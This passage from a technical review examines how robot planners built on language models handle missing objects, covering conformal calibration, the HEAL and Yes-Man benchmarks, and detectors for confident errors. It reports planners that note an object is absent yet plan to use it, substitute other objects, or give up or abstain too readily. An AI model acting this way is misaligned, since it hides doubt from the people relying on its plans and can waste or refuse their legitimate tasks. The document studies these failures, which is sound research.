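Longer tasks cross the limit more easily. KnowNo scores a sequence by its weakest step, a rule that Wang and colleagues kept in CoFineLLM, so one step with a missing object gives the entire task a score of 0.02. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of involving a missing object, about 10 percent of five-step tasks and about 18 percent of ten-step tasks contain such a step. If 15 percent of tasks are allowed to fail, the robot would never ask about missing objects on five-step tasks and would ask almost constantly on ten-step tasks.

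### The calibration data contain no missing objects

The calibration set may simply have no scenarios like this, as in KnowNo's own experiments. Suppose all 100 calibration scenarios are ordinary, and the robot then goes to work in homes where one task in ten names a missing object. On the other 90 it fails at the permitted rate, which means 13.5 failures. It also fails on all 10 with a missing object, for a total of 23.5 percent. If p is the share of tasks with a missing object, the overall failure rate is

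failure rate = ε(1 − p) + p

A stricter target of ε = 0.01 only partly lowers the failure rate, which is still 10.9 percent as long as the threshold stays above 0.02. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply here because the new tasks come from a different pool than the calibration scenarios.

A calibrated limit can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if every kind of case appears in the calibration data. Salem and colleagues calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions and then changed the proportions of the question groups. Under a moderate shift, a single overall threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47 percent of trials. They tested questions with written answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the problem is for robots.

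Adding scenarios with missing objects to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. If their share of the set is no more than the permitted failure rate, they count as permitted failures and the robot still doesn't ask for help. If their share is larger, the robot asks about almost everything.

### The scene description lists a dishwasher that isn't there

In this version, the object detector has mistaken the steel-fronted cabinet for a dishwasher and listed a dishwasher in the scene description. The planner gives 0.95 to "open the dishwasher and put the knives in it", which is the correct option according to that description.

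A person who labels this calibration scenario from the text marks the dishwasher step as correct. The scenario's κ is 0.05, among the lowest in the set, so it looks like one of the planner's easiest successes. If ten of the 100 scenarios are like this, all ten are among the 85 that pass. Coverage is then 85 percent relative to the text, but the robot succeeds in only 75 percent of tasks in the actual room. The detector's mistakes can also make the robot ask for help less often, because each of these low κ values tends to raise the threshold.

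A better planner wouldn't help. Checking the labels against the real room would help with the statistics. The correct label would become "An option not listed here" and κ would be 0.98, so these scenarios would affect the threshold in the same way as the other missing objects. But the robot still couldn't tell a false dishwasher from a real one. Ren and colleagues allow the scene description to come from either a detector or an oracle, a source that is always right, and a designer can rule this error out only with an oracle.

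### Coverage on average and coverage for each group

Statisticians call KnowNo's kind of guarantee marginal coverage, because it is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, write it as a weighted sum over groups. For the mix with ten missing objects in 100 tasks, the sum is

0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 0% = 85%

The 94.4 percent comes from 85 successes in the 90 ordinary tasks. *A Gentle Introduction* has a similar example, in which the prediction sets are always right for a group that makes up 90 percent of people and never right for the other 10 percent. The marginal coverage is then 90 percent, which looks fine.

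Group-wise coverage is a stronger requirement because the prediction set must contain the right answer at the target rate within each group. One way to achieve it is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. The ten scenarios with a missing object all have a κ of 0.98, so their threshold is 0.02, and the robot asks for help in all ten. The threshold for the other 90 no longer has to compensate for failures in those ten, so the robot can fail in 13 of the ordinary tasks, up from five. Overall success is about 87 percent.

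The amount of data this takes is modest. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives a minimum of 1/α − 1 examples per group, where α is the permitted failure rate. At 15 percent, that means six scenarios with a missing object. With fewer than six, every option enters the set and the robot always asks. With small groups the actual coverage also varies more between calibration sets, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes. By KnowNo's 99 percent standard for a particular calibration set, the group would need 29 scenarios. (If the threshold is the lowest correct score in a group of n, the chance of ending up below 85 percent coverage is 0.85 to the power n.)

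A designer might want separate thresholds for missing dishwashers, missing microwaves and so on, but finer groups need more data. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) address this in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* by pooling classes that have similar scores, an approach they tested on image collections with up to 1,000 classes. Groups can also overlap, since an ambiguous instruction may also name a missing object. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that handles any finite list of groups, overlapping or not.

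The finest group is one particular kitchen at one particular moment. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) discuss why nobody can guarantee coverage for a group that fine without extra assumptions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a proof for inputs that never repeat exactly, such as camera images. A method with that guarantee would have to include each possible answer, sensible or not, with at least the target probability. With five options and a target of 85 percent, a robot's sets would contain at least 4.25 options on average, so it would ask for help almost every time.

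### Knowing that an object is missing

The robot can use a separate threshold for scenes with missing objects only if it knows that something is missing. It can't tell this from the planner's confidence, because the score of 0.95 is the same as for a clear instruction in a kitchen with nothing missing. Salem and colleagues sort questions into groups partly by difficulty, which they estimate from the model's own behaviour. A method like that would probably put the dishwasher task among the easy ones.

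Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe two ways to protect a group without identifying it. One is to lower the permitted failure rate for all tasks. Permitting failures in only 1.5 percent of all tasks guarantees 85 percent coverage in any group that makes up at least 10 percent of tasks, because even if every failure fell in that group, at most 15 percent of its tasks would fail. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 0.02, so the robot again asks for help in nearly every task.

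The other way is to set a separate threshold for each answer. "An option not listed here" would get its own threshold, based on the scenarios in which it was correct. The robot doesn't need to know in advance whether an object is missing, because each option only has to pass its own threshold. In the example, the threshold for "not listed" would be 0.02, and the planner's own four options would keep a threshold near 0.2. The robot would then ask about the dishwasher, but it would also ask in every ordinary task in which "not listed" scored 0.02 or more. The number of needless questions depends on whether the planner tends to give "not listed" a higher score when something is missing, which it won't do if it doesn't use the scene description.

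The remaining option is a grounding check, which tests whether the objects named in a plan are in the scene, using evidence other than the planner's confidence. When the scene description is accurate, the check can simply look for "dishwasher" in the list of objects. If the detector has mistaken a cabinet for a dishwasher, the list contains that error, so the check needs another source, such as a second look at the room.

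The group-wise guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the check. If the check catches seven of the ten missing objects, the robot asks about those seven. It treats the other three tasks as ordinary, acts without asking, and fails. If the check also wrongly flags nine of the 90 ordinary tasks, the robot asks nine unnecessary questions. Once the robot has established that the kitchen has no dishwasher, it can tell the person so without using a confidence score, so the separate threshold adds little.

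## HEAL: how often planners use objects that are not in the scene

The worked example assumed that the planner used the missing dishwasher every time. Real models use missing objects less often, and the rate depends on the model and on how badly the instruction fits the scene. Chakraborty and colleagues measured this rate by giving 12 language models household tasks that did not match the scene and counting the absent objects in the output.

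### How the test works

HEAL extends an existing benchmark that runs in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model receives an instruction and a scene description that lists every object, its current state and the states it could take. It then writes goals in a formal notation. A goal gives either the state an object should end up in, such as "washing machine: on", or a relation between two objects, such as "clothes inside washing machine". Other software turns the goals into actions, so a goal that names an absent object affects everything the robot does afterwards.

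Chakraborty and colleagues changed the benchmark's prompts in four ways, which gave 2,574 test cases:

- They added distractors to the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in up to three household objects that the task didn't need and the scene didn't contain, for example by putting the washing machine "near the dishwasher".
- They removed needed objects from the scene description, such as the washing machine in a laundry task.
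- They renamed objects in the scene description, so that the instruction mentioned a "washing machine" and the list had a "washer".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that a model had to pick up a phone in a scene with a stereo and a trash can.

The task is still possible when distractors are added or objects are renamed, so the model should write its usual goals. When a needed object is removed or the scene is replaced, only a refusal or an empty plan counts as correct. This is strict for removed objects, since a robot could sensibly load the washing machine when only the soap is missing. The test always treats the altered object list as accurate, so it covers absent objects that come from the instruction or the planner, but not objects that a detector wrongly reports.

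The output was text, so two measures from research on image captions could be adapted to it. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is a share of what the model mentioned:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) starts from a list of objects known to be absent, such as the distractors or the removed objects, and checks whether each one appears in the output:

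POPE = absent objects that appear in the output / absent objects checked

Suppose the washing machine and the soap are both gone, and the model writes goals for the clothes, the basket and the washing machine. One of the three objects it mentions is absent, so CHAIR is 33 percent. One of the two absent objects appears, so POPE is 50 percent.

POPE and CHAIR can differ a lot. When GPT-4o worked on BEHAVIOR tasks with the scene replaced, POPE was 9.9 percent and CHAIR was 31.9 percent. One likely reason is that the model often wrote few goals or none, so a few absent objects made up a large share of what it did write. The rates below are POPE unless stated otherwise, and they are based on counts of objects, not of tasks that went wrong.

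### Rates in VirtualHome

This table gives the percentage of absent objects that appeared in the output for some of the models.

| Planner | Distractors added | Needed objects removed | Objects renamed | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 5.2 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
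| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.2 | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 66.8 |

On the original prompts, 1 percent of the objects in GPT-4o's output were not in the scene, as measured by CHAIR. When the scene was replaced, the share was 36.8 percent.

The larger models mostly ignored distractors. They used absent objects far more often when the task couldn't be done without them, as in "put the knives in the dishwasher" when there is no dishwasher. The column for removed objects, where the rates run from 8 to 51 percent, is the closest match to a normal kitchen that lacks only the dishwasher. In the worked example, ten tasks in 100 named a missing object, so a planner that used the object half the time would include it in its plan for about five of them.

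Most models used absent objects most often when the scene was unrelated to the task, although that mismatch should be the easiest to notice. The way the test counts may partly explain this. Replacing the scene removes every object the task needs, including the central ones that models tend to mention, while removing objects at random also takes out minor ones that models often leave out anyway.

The renaming column is the weakest evidence of hallucination, because a model that writes "washing machine" when the list has "washer" has used the wrong name for an object that is there. The mistake can still make a robot fail if its software needs the exact name.

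Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome. With the scene replaced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used none of the absent objects, and the worst model, a small one, used 25.7 percent. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the instructions. BEHAVIOR tasks name simple movements, such as placing a modem under a table, while VirtualHome tasks leave more for the model to fill in. The instructions people give at home are probably closer to those in VirtualHome.

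HEAL tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In VirtualHome, thinking lowered the hallucination rate when the task was possible, from 5.2 to 0.2 percent with distractors and from 20.0 to 7.8 percent with renamed objects. When the task was impossible, thinking raised the rate from 39.0 to 50.9 percent with objects removed and from 47.1 to 61.9 percent with the scene replaced. The extra reasoning that helps the model complete a task may also lead it to explain away a missing object.

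### Evidence that priors fill the gap

One of HEAL's laundry instructions tells the robot to put "the soap and clothes into the washing machine", so models that restored a missing washing machine but not missing soap were not simply copying the instruction. A prior that links laundry with washing machines would explain the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that the washing machine is central to the task and the soap is a detail. Chakraborty and colleagues found that models mostly restored central objects, but they don't report the rates for individual objects that would distinguish the two explanations.

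Models also invented details. One model, told to put "the books" into a carton when the scene description no longer listed them, wrote goals for two separate books. Another was told not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, and added a goal of not touching "printer.n.01_1". That goal is harmless because the robot can't touch an absent printer, but the label follows the simulator's naming pattern, so nothing in it distinguishes the invented printer from a real one.

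The clearest evidence comes from the written reasoning of two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. In a scene with a table, a cupboard and a plate, both noted that the list of objects had no washing machine. One then decided to include a washing machine because the task implied one. In a scene that held only coffee-related objects, a model told to switch on the TV wrote that it wasn't sure, then assumed that the TV was there. In these cases, the models identified the contradiction but followed the instruction. The resulting goals mention the object as if it were real, so software that reads only the goals cannot detect the doubt. These are a few examples from small models, and a model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer.

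### Telling the model what it got wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on three small models. General feedback told the model that its first answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to revise. Specific feedback told it which objects were not in the scene. The table gives the results with the scene replaced, again as the percentage of absent objects that appeared.

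| Planner | No feedback | General feedback | Feedback naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

General feedback changed little. Feedback that named the absent objects worked much better, lowering the rates to between 5 and 20 percent when only some objects had been removed. But when the whole scene was wrong, the models still used a quarter to two-fifths of the absent objects, even after being told the scene did not contain them.

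Naming the absent objects also requires a program that can identify them. In HEAL, that takes only a comparison of the planner's output with the list of objects in the scene. After making this comparison, a robot could stop and tell the person that there is no dishwasher instead of having the planner try again.

A smaller experiment compared ways of showing the scene to three vision-language models. Depending on the model, 31.8 to 46.9 percent of the distractors appeared in the output with a picture alone, 30.3 to 41.5 percent with a text list, and 24.1 to 36.4 percent with both. Every model did a little better with both the picture and the list. The experiment used only distractors, because removing objects would have meant changing the simulator's images. It is therefore unclear whether a picture helps a planner notice that a needed object is missing.

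### The shower instead of the washing machine

A planner can avoid the absent object and still fail by acting on a different one. One model was told to turn on the washing machine in a scene that had a bathroom and a shower, and it wrote a goal to turn on the shower. Another was told to pick up and stroke a cat. It correctly wrote that there was no cat, then planned to pick up a pair of trousers. A third was told to wax the dust off a vehicle and planned to remove dust from a bed and a door.

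CHAIR and POPE count these outputs as free of hallucination because every object in them exists. A check that only looks up names in the scene description would pass them too.

Among the outputs that used no absent objects, Chakraborty and colleagues counted refusals and empty plans, which are the correct answers when the task is impossible. When the scene was replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in 73.7 percent of these outputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.4 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 43.3 percent and Llama-3.3-70B in 19.0 percent. When needed objects were removed, Gemini 2.0 Flash was again the best, at 20.0 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 5.7 percent. Some of the remaining outputs in that condition were probably reasonable partial plans, such as loading the machine without soap, but a partial plan isn't reasonable when the scene contains nothing relevant.

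Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the only model that sometimes refused in words, for example by responding that it had no information about a light. The other models that abstained returned an empty plan. An empty plan keeps the robot from doing harm, but it gives no explanation to the person who asked for clean clothes.

### No confidence scores and no help requests

Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure the planners' confidence or test whether they would ask a person for help. A model that put a missing washing machine in its goals may have been close to leaving it out, in which case a system like KnowNo might have asked. The hallucination rates therefore do not show how often planners would fail without asking for help. Tests of confidence in language and vision-language models address more directly whether models tend to be sure of such errors.

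The study also evaluated only the written goals, so no real or simulated robot carried out the plans. The planners were weak even on unaltered VirtualHome prompts, where at most a third of the goals that five of the larger models wrote matched the reference goals. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current planners.

### Planners from 2026

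Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested more recent models on 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. A robot should not simply carry out any of their 6,069 instructions, 1,250 of which named an object that wasn't in the picture, such as a rubber duck. Each model had to describe what it would do as a robot. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each answer as a plan or an abstention, counting refusals and questions to the person as abstentions. Its classifications matched human labels in 97.5 percent of 200 cases.

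| Planner | Abstained when the object was absent | Abstained when several objects fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% |

Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.4 planned to act in nine out of ten cases where the object was absent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, did best. More reasoning again led to worse results. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7 percent of absent-object instructions with reasoning off and 4.6 percent at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning leads models to build workarounds. Across all kinds of instruction, they classified 430 of GPT-5.4's failures as invented targets, meaning that the model described a specific object that nothing in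 the picture supported.

The models abstained much more often for absent objects than for ambiguous ones. These planners had no calibrated scores to compare, so nothing made them check whether two options were equally good, and they generally picked one. That is why the result seems to contradict the idea that help requests suit ambiguity.

The objects' absence was also unusually easy to notice. To make sure the objects were absent, Yeke and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list ones that would be surprising or implausible in each scene. A model has no prior expectation of a rubber duck on a workbench, as it would of a dishwasher in a kitchen, so the test probably understates the problem for expected objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it chose the absent objects.

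However, a photograph shows only part of a room, so a robot can reasonably offer to look for the duck. This may help explain why GPT-5.4-mini refused far more often in the apartment test by Sobczak and colleagues, where its prompt contained a full map.

On 1,000 of the instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to abstain to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 15.4 to 88.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2 to 90.8 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. However, abstaining was the right answer to every instruction in the test, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. These figures therefore don't measure how many valid instructions the same prompt would make a robot refuse.

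In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that simply adding a "not found" action can make an agent give up before it has searched properly. They built navigation tasks around targets that are plausible but absent, which is closer to the dishwasher case. A language model replaced the real target in each instruction with something else that could have been there, and a vision-language model verified that it wasn't. The agent has to go to the right room and search it before reporting that the target is missing.

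### Robots that act without writing a plan

Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into movements, without a written plan that a person or program could check for absent objects. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight of these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of tests, they replaced an object or destination in the instruction with something absent from the scene, though the original task was still physically possible.

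On average, the robots completed the original task in 89.8 percent of runs with the valid instruction and in 64.3 percent of runs with the invalid one. They usually ignored the absent object and did what they had learned to do in that scene. This resembles the shower case, although here the substitute probably comes from memorised training episodes.

A robot that failed an invalid task had not necessarily detected a problem. Hou and colleagues examined runs, across all types of invalid instruction, in which a model completed the valid task but failed the matching invalid one. The gripper still covered an average of 59 to 74 percent of its usual approach to the original object, depending on the model. Prompting the model to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. With OpenVLA, an open-source model, the prompt cut completions under invalid instructions by 5.4 percentage points, but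 it also cut success on valid ones by 20.2 points.

Two smaller results show the same behavior. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up salad dressing reached for the place where the bottle usually stood, although the bottle was gone. *OGAM* (2026) reports that in 43 of 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the instructed one. Most of those 87 instructions were impossible, but OpenVLA also completed none of the 24 possible ones, so its failures went well beyond absent objects.

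### Training robots to refuse

Some groups change the training instead of the prompt. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on pairs of instructions, one valid and one that mentions an object or condition absent from the scene. Their system, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, learns to recognise the invalid instruction, explain the problem and suggest an alternative. They report that it improved detection of such instructions by 58.89 percent over the baselines and successful responses to them by 27.89 percent, with no loss on feasible tasks, the comparison missing from the prompting results above. However, the same model still judges the instruction and produces the actions, and it could fail to notice the absence of an object that it strongly expects to see.

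A robot may also discover the problem late, when it is already holding the knives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this for forbidden tasks, not absent objects, in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They let an ordinary model begin a task, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but did so in nearly every run when they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

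Liu and colleagues then trained a model to keep its arm still and its grip unchanged at every stage of a forbidden task, while practising its other tasks as before. After a handover, it completed the forbidden tasks in 1.3 percent of runs, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model, and it dropped nothing. In two of the three LIBERO task sets, it succeeded at 96.9 and 93.1 percent of the permitted tasks. If a robot holding knives faced a bare wall, holding still would at least give someone time to step in.

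## Confident errors in language and vision-language models

HEAL counted the absent objects in planners' output but did not record the planners' confidence in them. A robot that uses KnowNo's rule asks for help only when the planner's scores indicate uncertainty, so the rule's usefulness depends on whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that answer factual questions, because researchers can check thousands of those answers against an answer key.

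### Errors that repeat in every sample

Many methods for detecting errors assume that a model's answers vary when it is unsure, so that agreement among repeated samples suggests a right answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that break this assumption. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives again in every sample. They identified such errors in science questions (a collection called SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) as follows:

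1. The model answers a question with all randomness switched off, which gives its single preferred answer.
2. A larger model compares this answer with the reference answer. When people checked 300 of these gradings, they disagreed with one.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model answers the same question 15 more times with some randomness switched on.
4. A language program tests whether the answers mean the same thing. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other.
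5. If all 16 answers are equivalent, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

Under this strict definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times out of 16 has made an inconsistent error. The equivalent of a consistent error would be a planner writing "open the dishwasher" all 16 times in a kitchen without a dishwasher. The version of KnowNo that counts votes among repeated samples would then give that step the highest possible score.

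### Four ways to detect an error

Tan and colleagues tested four families of detector on both types of error. Each detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong.

- Token probability averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. A low average suggests an error. This is a relative of KnowNo's score, which uses the probability of a single letter.
- Self-assessment shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability that the model gives to "true".
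- Semantic entropy draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.
- A probe is a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes the answer. It learns from examples of right and wrong answers.

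Tan and colleagues built separate test sets to compare the two types of error fairly, with equal numbers of wrong answers and matching numbers of right ones. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on the science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
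| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Uncertainty is a good guide to inconsistent errors but not to self-consistent ones. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, ranked an inconsistent error as more uncertain than a right answer 88 percent of the time. It did worse than chance on self-consistent errors because their samples agree, which gives them low entropy. If every self-consistent error had an entropy of exactly zero, no right answer could have a lower one, so the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Any right answer whose samples varied a little would seem more uncertain than the errors and lower the AUROC further. Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

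Token probability remained somewhat useful for Llama, but on the same science questions its score fell to 0.46 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The probes did best, which suggests that the hidden state holds some information about errors that does not appear in the answers. But probes need labelled training examples, and they lost accuracy when the questions came from a different collection. A probe for a robot planner would presumably need examples of plans with missing objects.

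As in the earlier example with eight plans, a decent overall AUROC can hide poor detection of self-consistent errors. If a fifth of a model's errors were self-consistent, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on those and 0.88 on the rest, its AUROC over all errors would be the weighted average 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.80.

### Larger models and second models

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger planner may therefore make fewer mistakes in total but show no sign of doubt in a larger share of them. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

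Self-consistent errors differ between models, however. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. This suggested using a second model as a verifier. In the cross-model probe, the verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the verifier's hidden state. The final score combines the two probes:

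score = (1 − λ) × (probe on the first model) + λ × (probe on the verifier)

The weight λ is the value that works best on validation questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, adding a verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 for probes trained on another dataset, and from 0.79 to 0.87 for probes trained on the same dataset. The verifier has to process the answer only once, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

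Even a small verifier helped. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone reached 0.825 and a probe on Llama 3.2 3B alone reached 0.813, but the combination reached 0.845, so the two models must have held partly different information. With Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, the combination reached 0.879. With the largest Qwen model as the verifier, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state.

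The low overlap between models' errors may not hold when the missing object is a dishwasher. Two models can easily make different errors about obscure trivia, but they are more likely to share the widespread prior that kitchens have dishwashers.

### Certain errors despite known answers

Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors. One possible cause is that the model learned something false or never learned the right answer. A planner that hallucinates a dishwasher in a kitchen without one has a different problem, because the scene description in its prompt already contains the right answer.

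In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied a closer parallel, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can answer correctly. They took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and put harmless text in front of each one. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the text contained small spelling mistakes. Some of the model's answers became wrong, and Simhi and colleagues measured its certainty in them.

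They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were still classified as certain.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made this worse. In the child version, about 20 percent of the original Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of 0.9 or more. Robot planners generally use instruction-tuned models, so the second figure is more relevant. The Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its wrong answers as the one with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

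Confident errors recurred on the same questions across prompts more often than expected by chance. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27 percent, compared with about 4 percent for randomly chosen sets of wrong answers of the same size.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts wrong answers by whether the model can produce the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. To test the first distinction, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations in a direction meant to favour true answers. This removed up to 22 percent of the wrong answers to questions the model could answer, and less than 8 percent of the others. In 9 to 43 percent of the cases they examined, the model was certain of a wrong answer although it could produce the right one. Some methods for reducing hallucinations did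 well on average but failed disproportionately on these errors. A probe trained on them did only 1 to 5 percent better than the general methods.

The closest parallel in robot planning is the HEAL models that noted an object was missing and used it anyway. But the questions in these two studies test facts learned during training, and their prompts did not contain the answers.

### Reasoning before answering

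Current planners often write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually makes them more accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how this reasoning affects the remaining errors. The two models tested, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, can run with reasoning on or off, so any difference between the modes comes from the reasoning and not from training or size. Each model answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions eight times.

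For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. With the smaller model on hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The increase could have occurred because a model that answers correctly more often gets a different set of questions wrong. But when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, reasoning still raised the probability in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

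But reasoning also reduced errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. Agreement among samples also remained a good signal over all questions, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.94, slightly lower than without reasoning. A robot that uses reasoning could therefore fail less often but give less warning when it does fail.

The probability of the answer became harder to interpret. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six confidence signals. For the smaller model, a more probable answer counted as more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. His explanation is that the written reasoning settles the answer in advance, so the final probability shows how firmly the model has committed to it. For the larger model, a more probable answer counted as more likely to be wrong in both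 modes, so the reversal appeared in only one of the two models.

A planner that reasons before it picks a lettered option, as introspective planning does, could have the same problem. In Liang and colleagues' tests, however, reasoning reduced silent errors, mostly on instructions with several plausible readings. Reasoning can help a planner notice a second bowl but still lead it to commit confidently to using a dishwasher that isn't there.

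Althoubi also describes an audit by Kaihua Ding (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on hard science questions even though more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options, since shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Althoubi cautions that the data came from runs that students submitted separately, without records of the exact model version, which limits the precision of the 48 percent figure.

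### Permission to say "I don't know"

A simpler remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested what this changes with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They rephrased each question in several ways that add no hints, and varied the instructions and the amount of randomness. Each question that the model first got wrong then fell into one of three groups:

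- a semantic illusion, if at least one variation produced the right answer
- an expressed uncertainty, if none did but the model admitted doubt in at least one variation
- a confabulation, if the model was wrong every time and never admitted doubt

A confabulation in this sense is close to a self-consistent error, but the tests differ. Tan and colleagues asked each question repeatedly in the same words and required the same wrong answer each time, while Kim and colleagues reworded the question and allowed the wrong answers to vary.

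When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 percent of the errors were confabulations and 2 percent were expressions of uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that the model could say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 percent. Many errors that looked confident therefore came from models that could express doubt when the instructions allowed it. Similarly, Yeke and colleagues found that an explicit abstention policy made robot planners decline far more often.

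The gain for a robot would probably be smaller, because a robot normally uses a single wording. A question left the confabulation group if any variation of it made the model express doubt, even if the model answered the original wording with a confident falsehood. The semantic illusions, the largest group, hardly changed, going from 62 to 64 percent.

The errors that stayed in the confabulation group were also hard to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34 percent of confabulations under the answer-only instructions and 50 percent of those that remained after the added instruction, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest error scores to answers in the uncertainty group, where the model might have admitted its doubt anyway. Of the signals tested, those read from internal states detected confabulations best.

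Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, while other methods corrected almost none. A robot planner would get outside information by looking at the kitchen again. The correction rate could be higher for a robot, because a second look would show directly whether there is a dishwasher, whereas retrieved text may not contain the missing fact.

### The confidence of a model that judges answers

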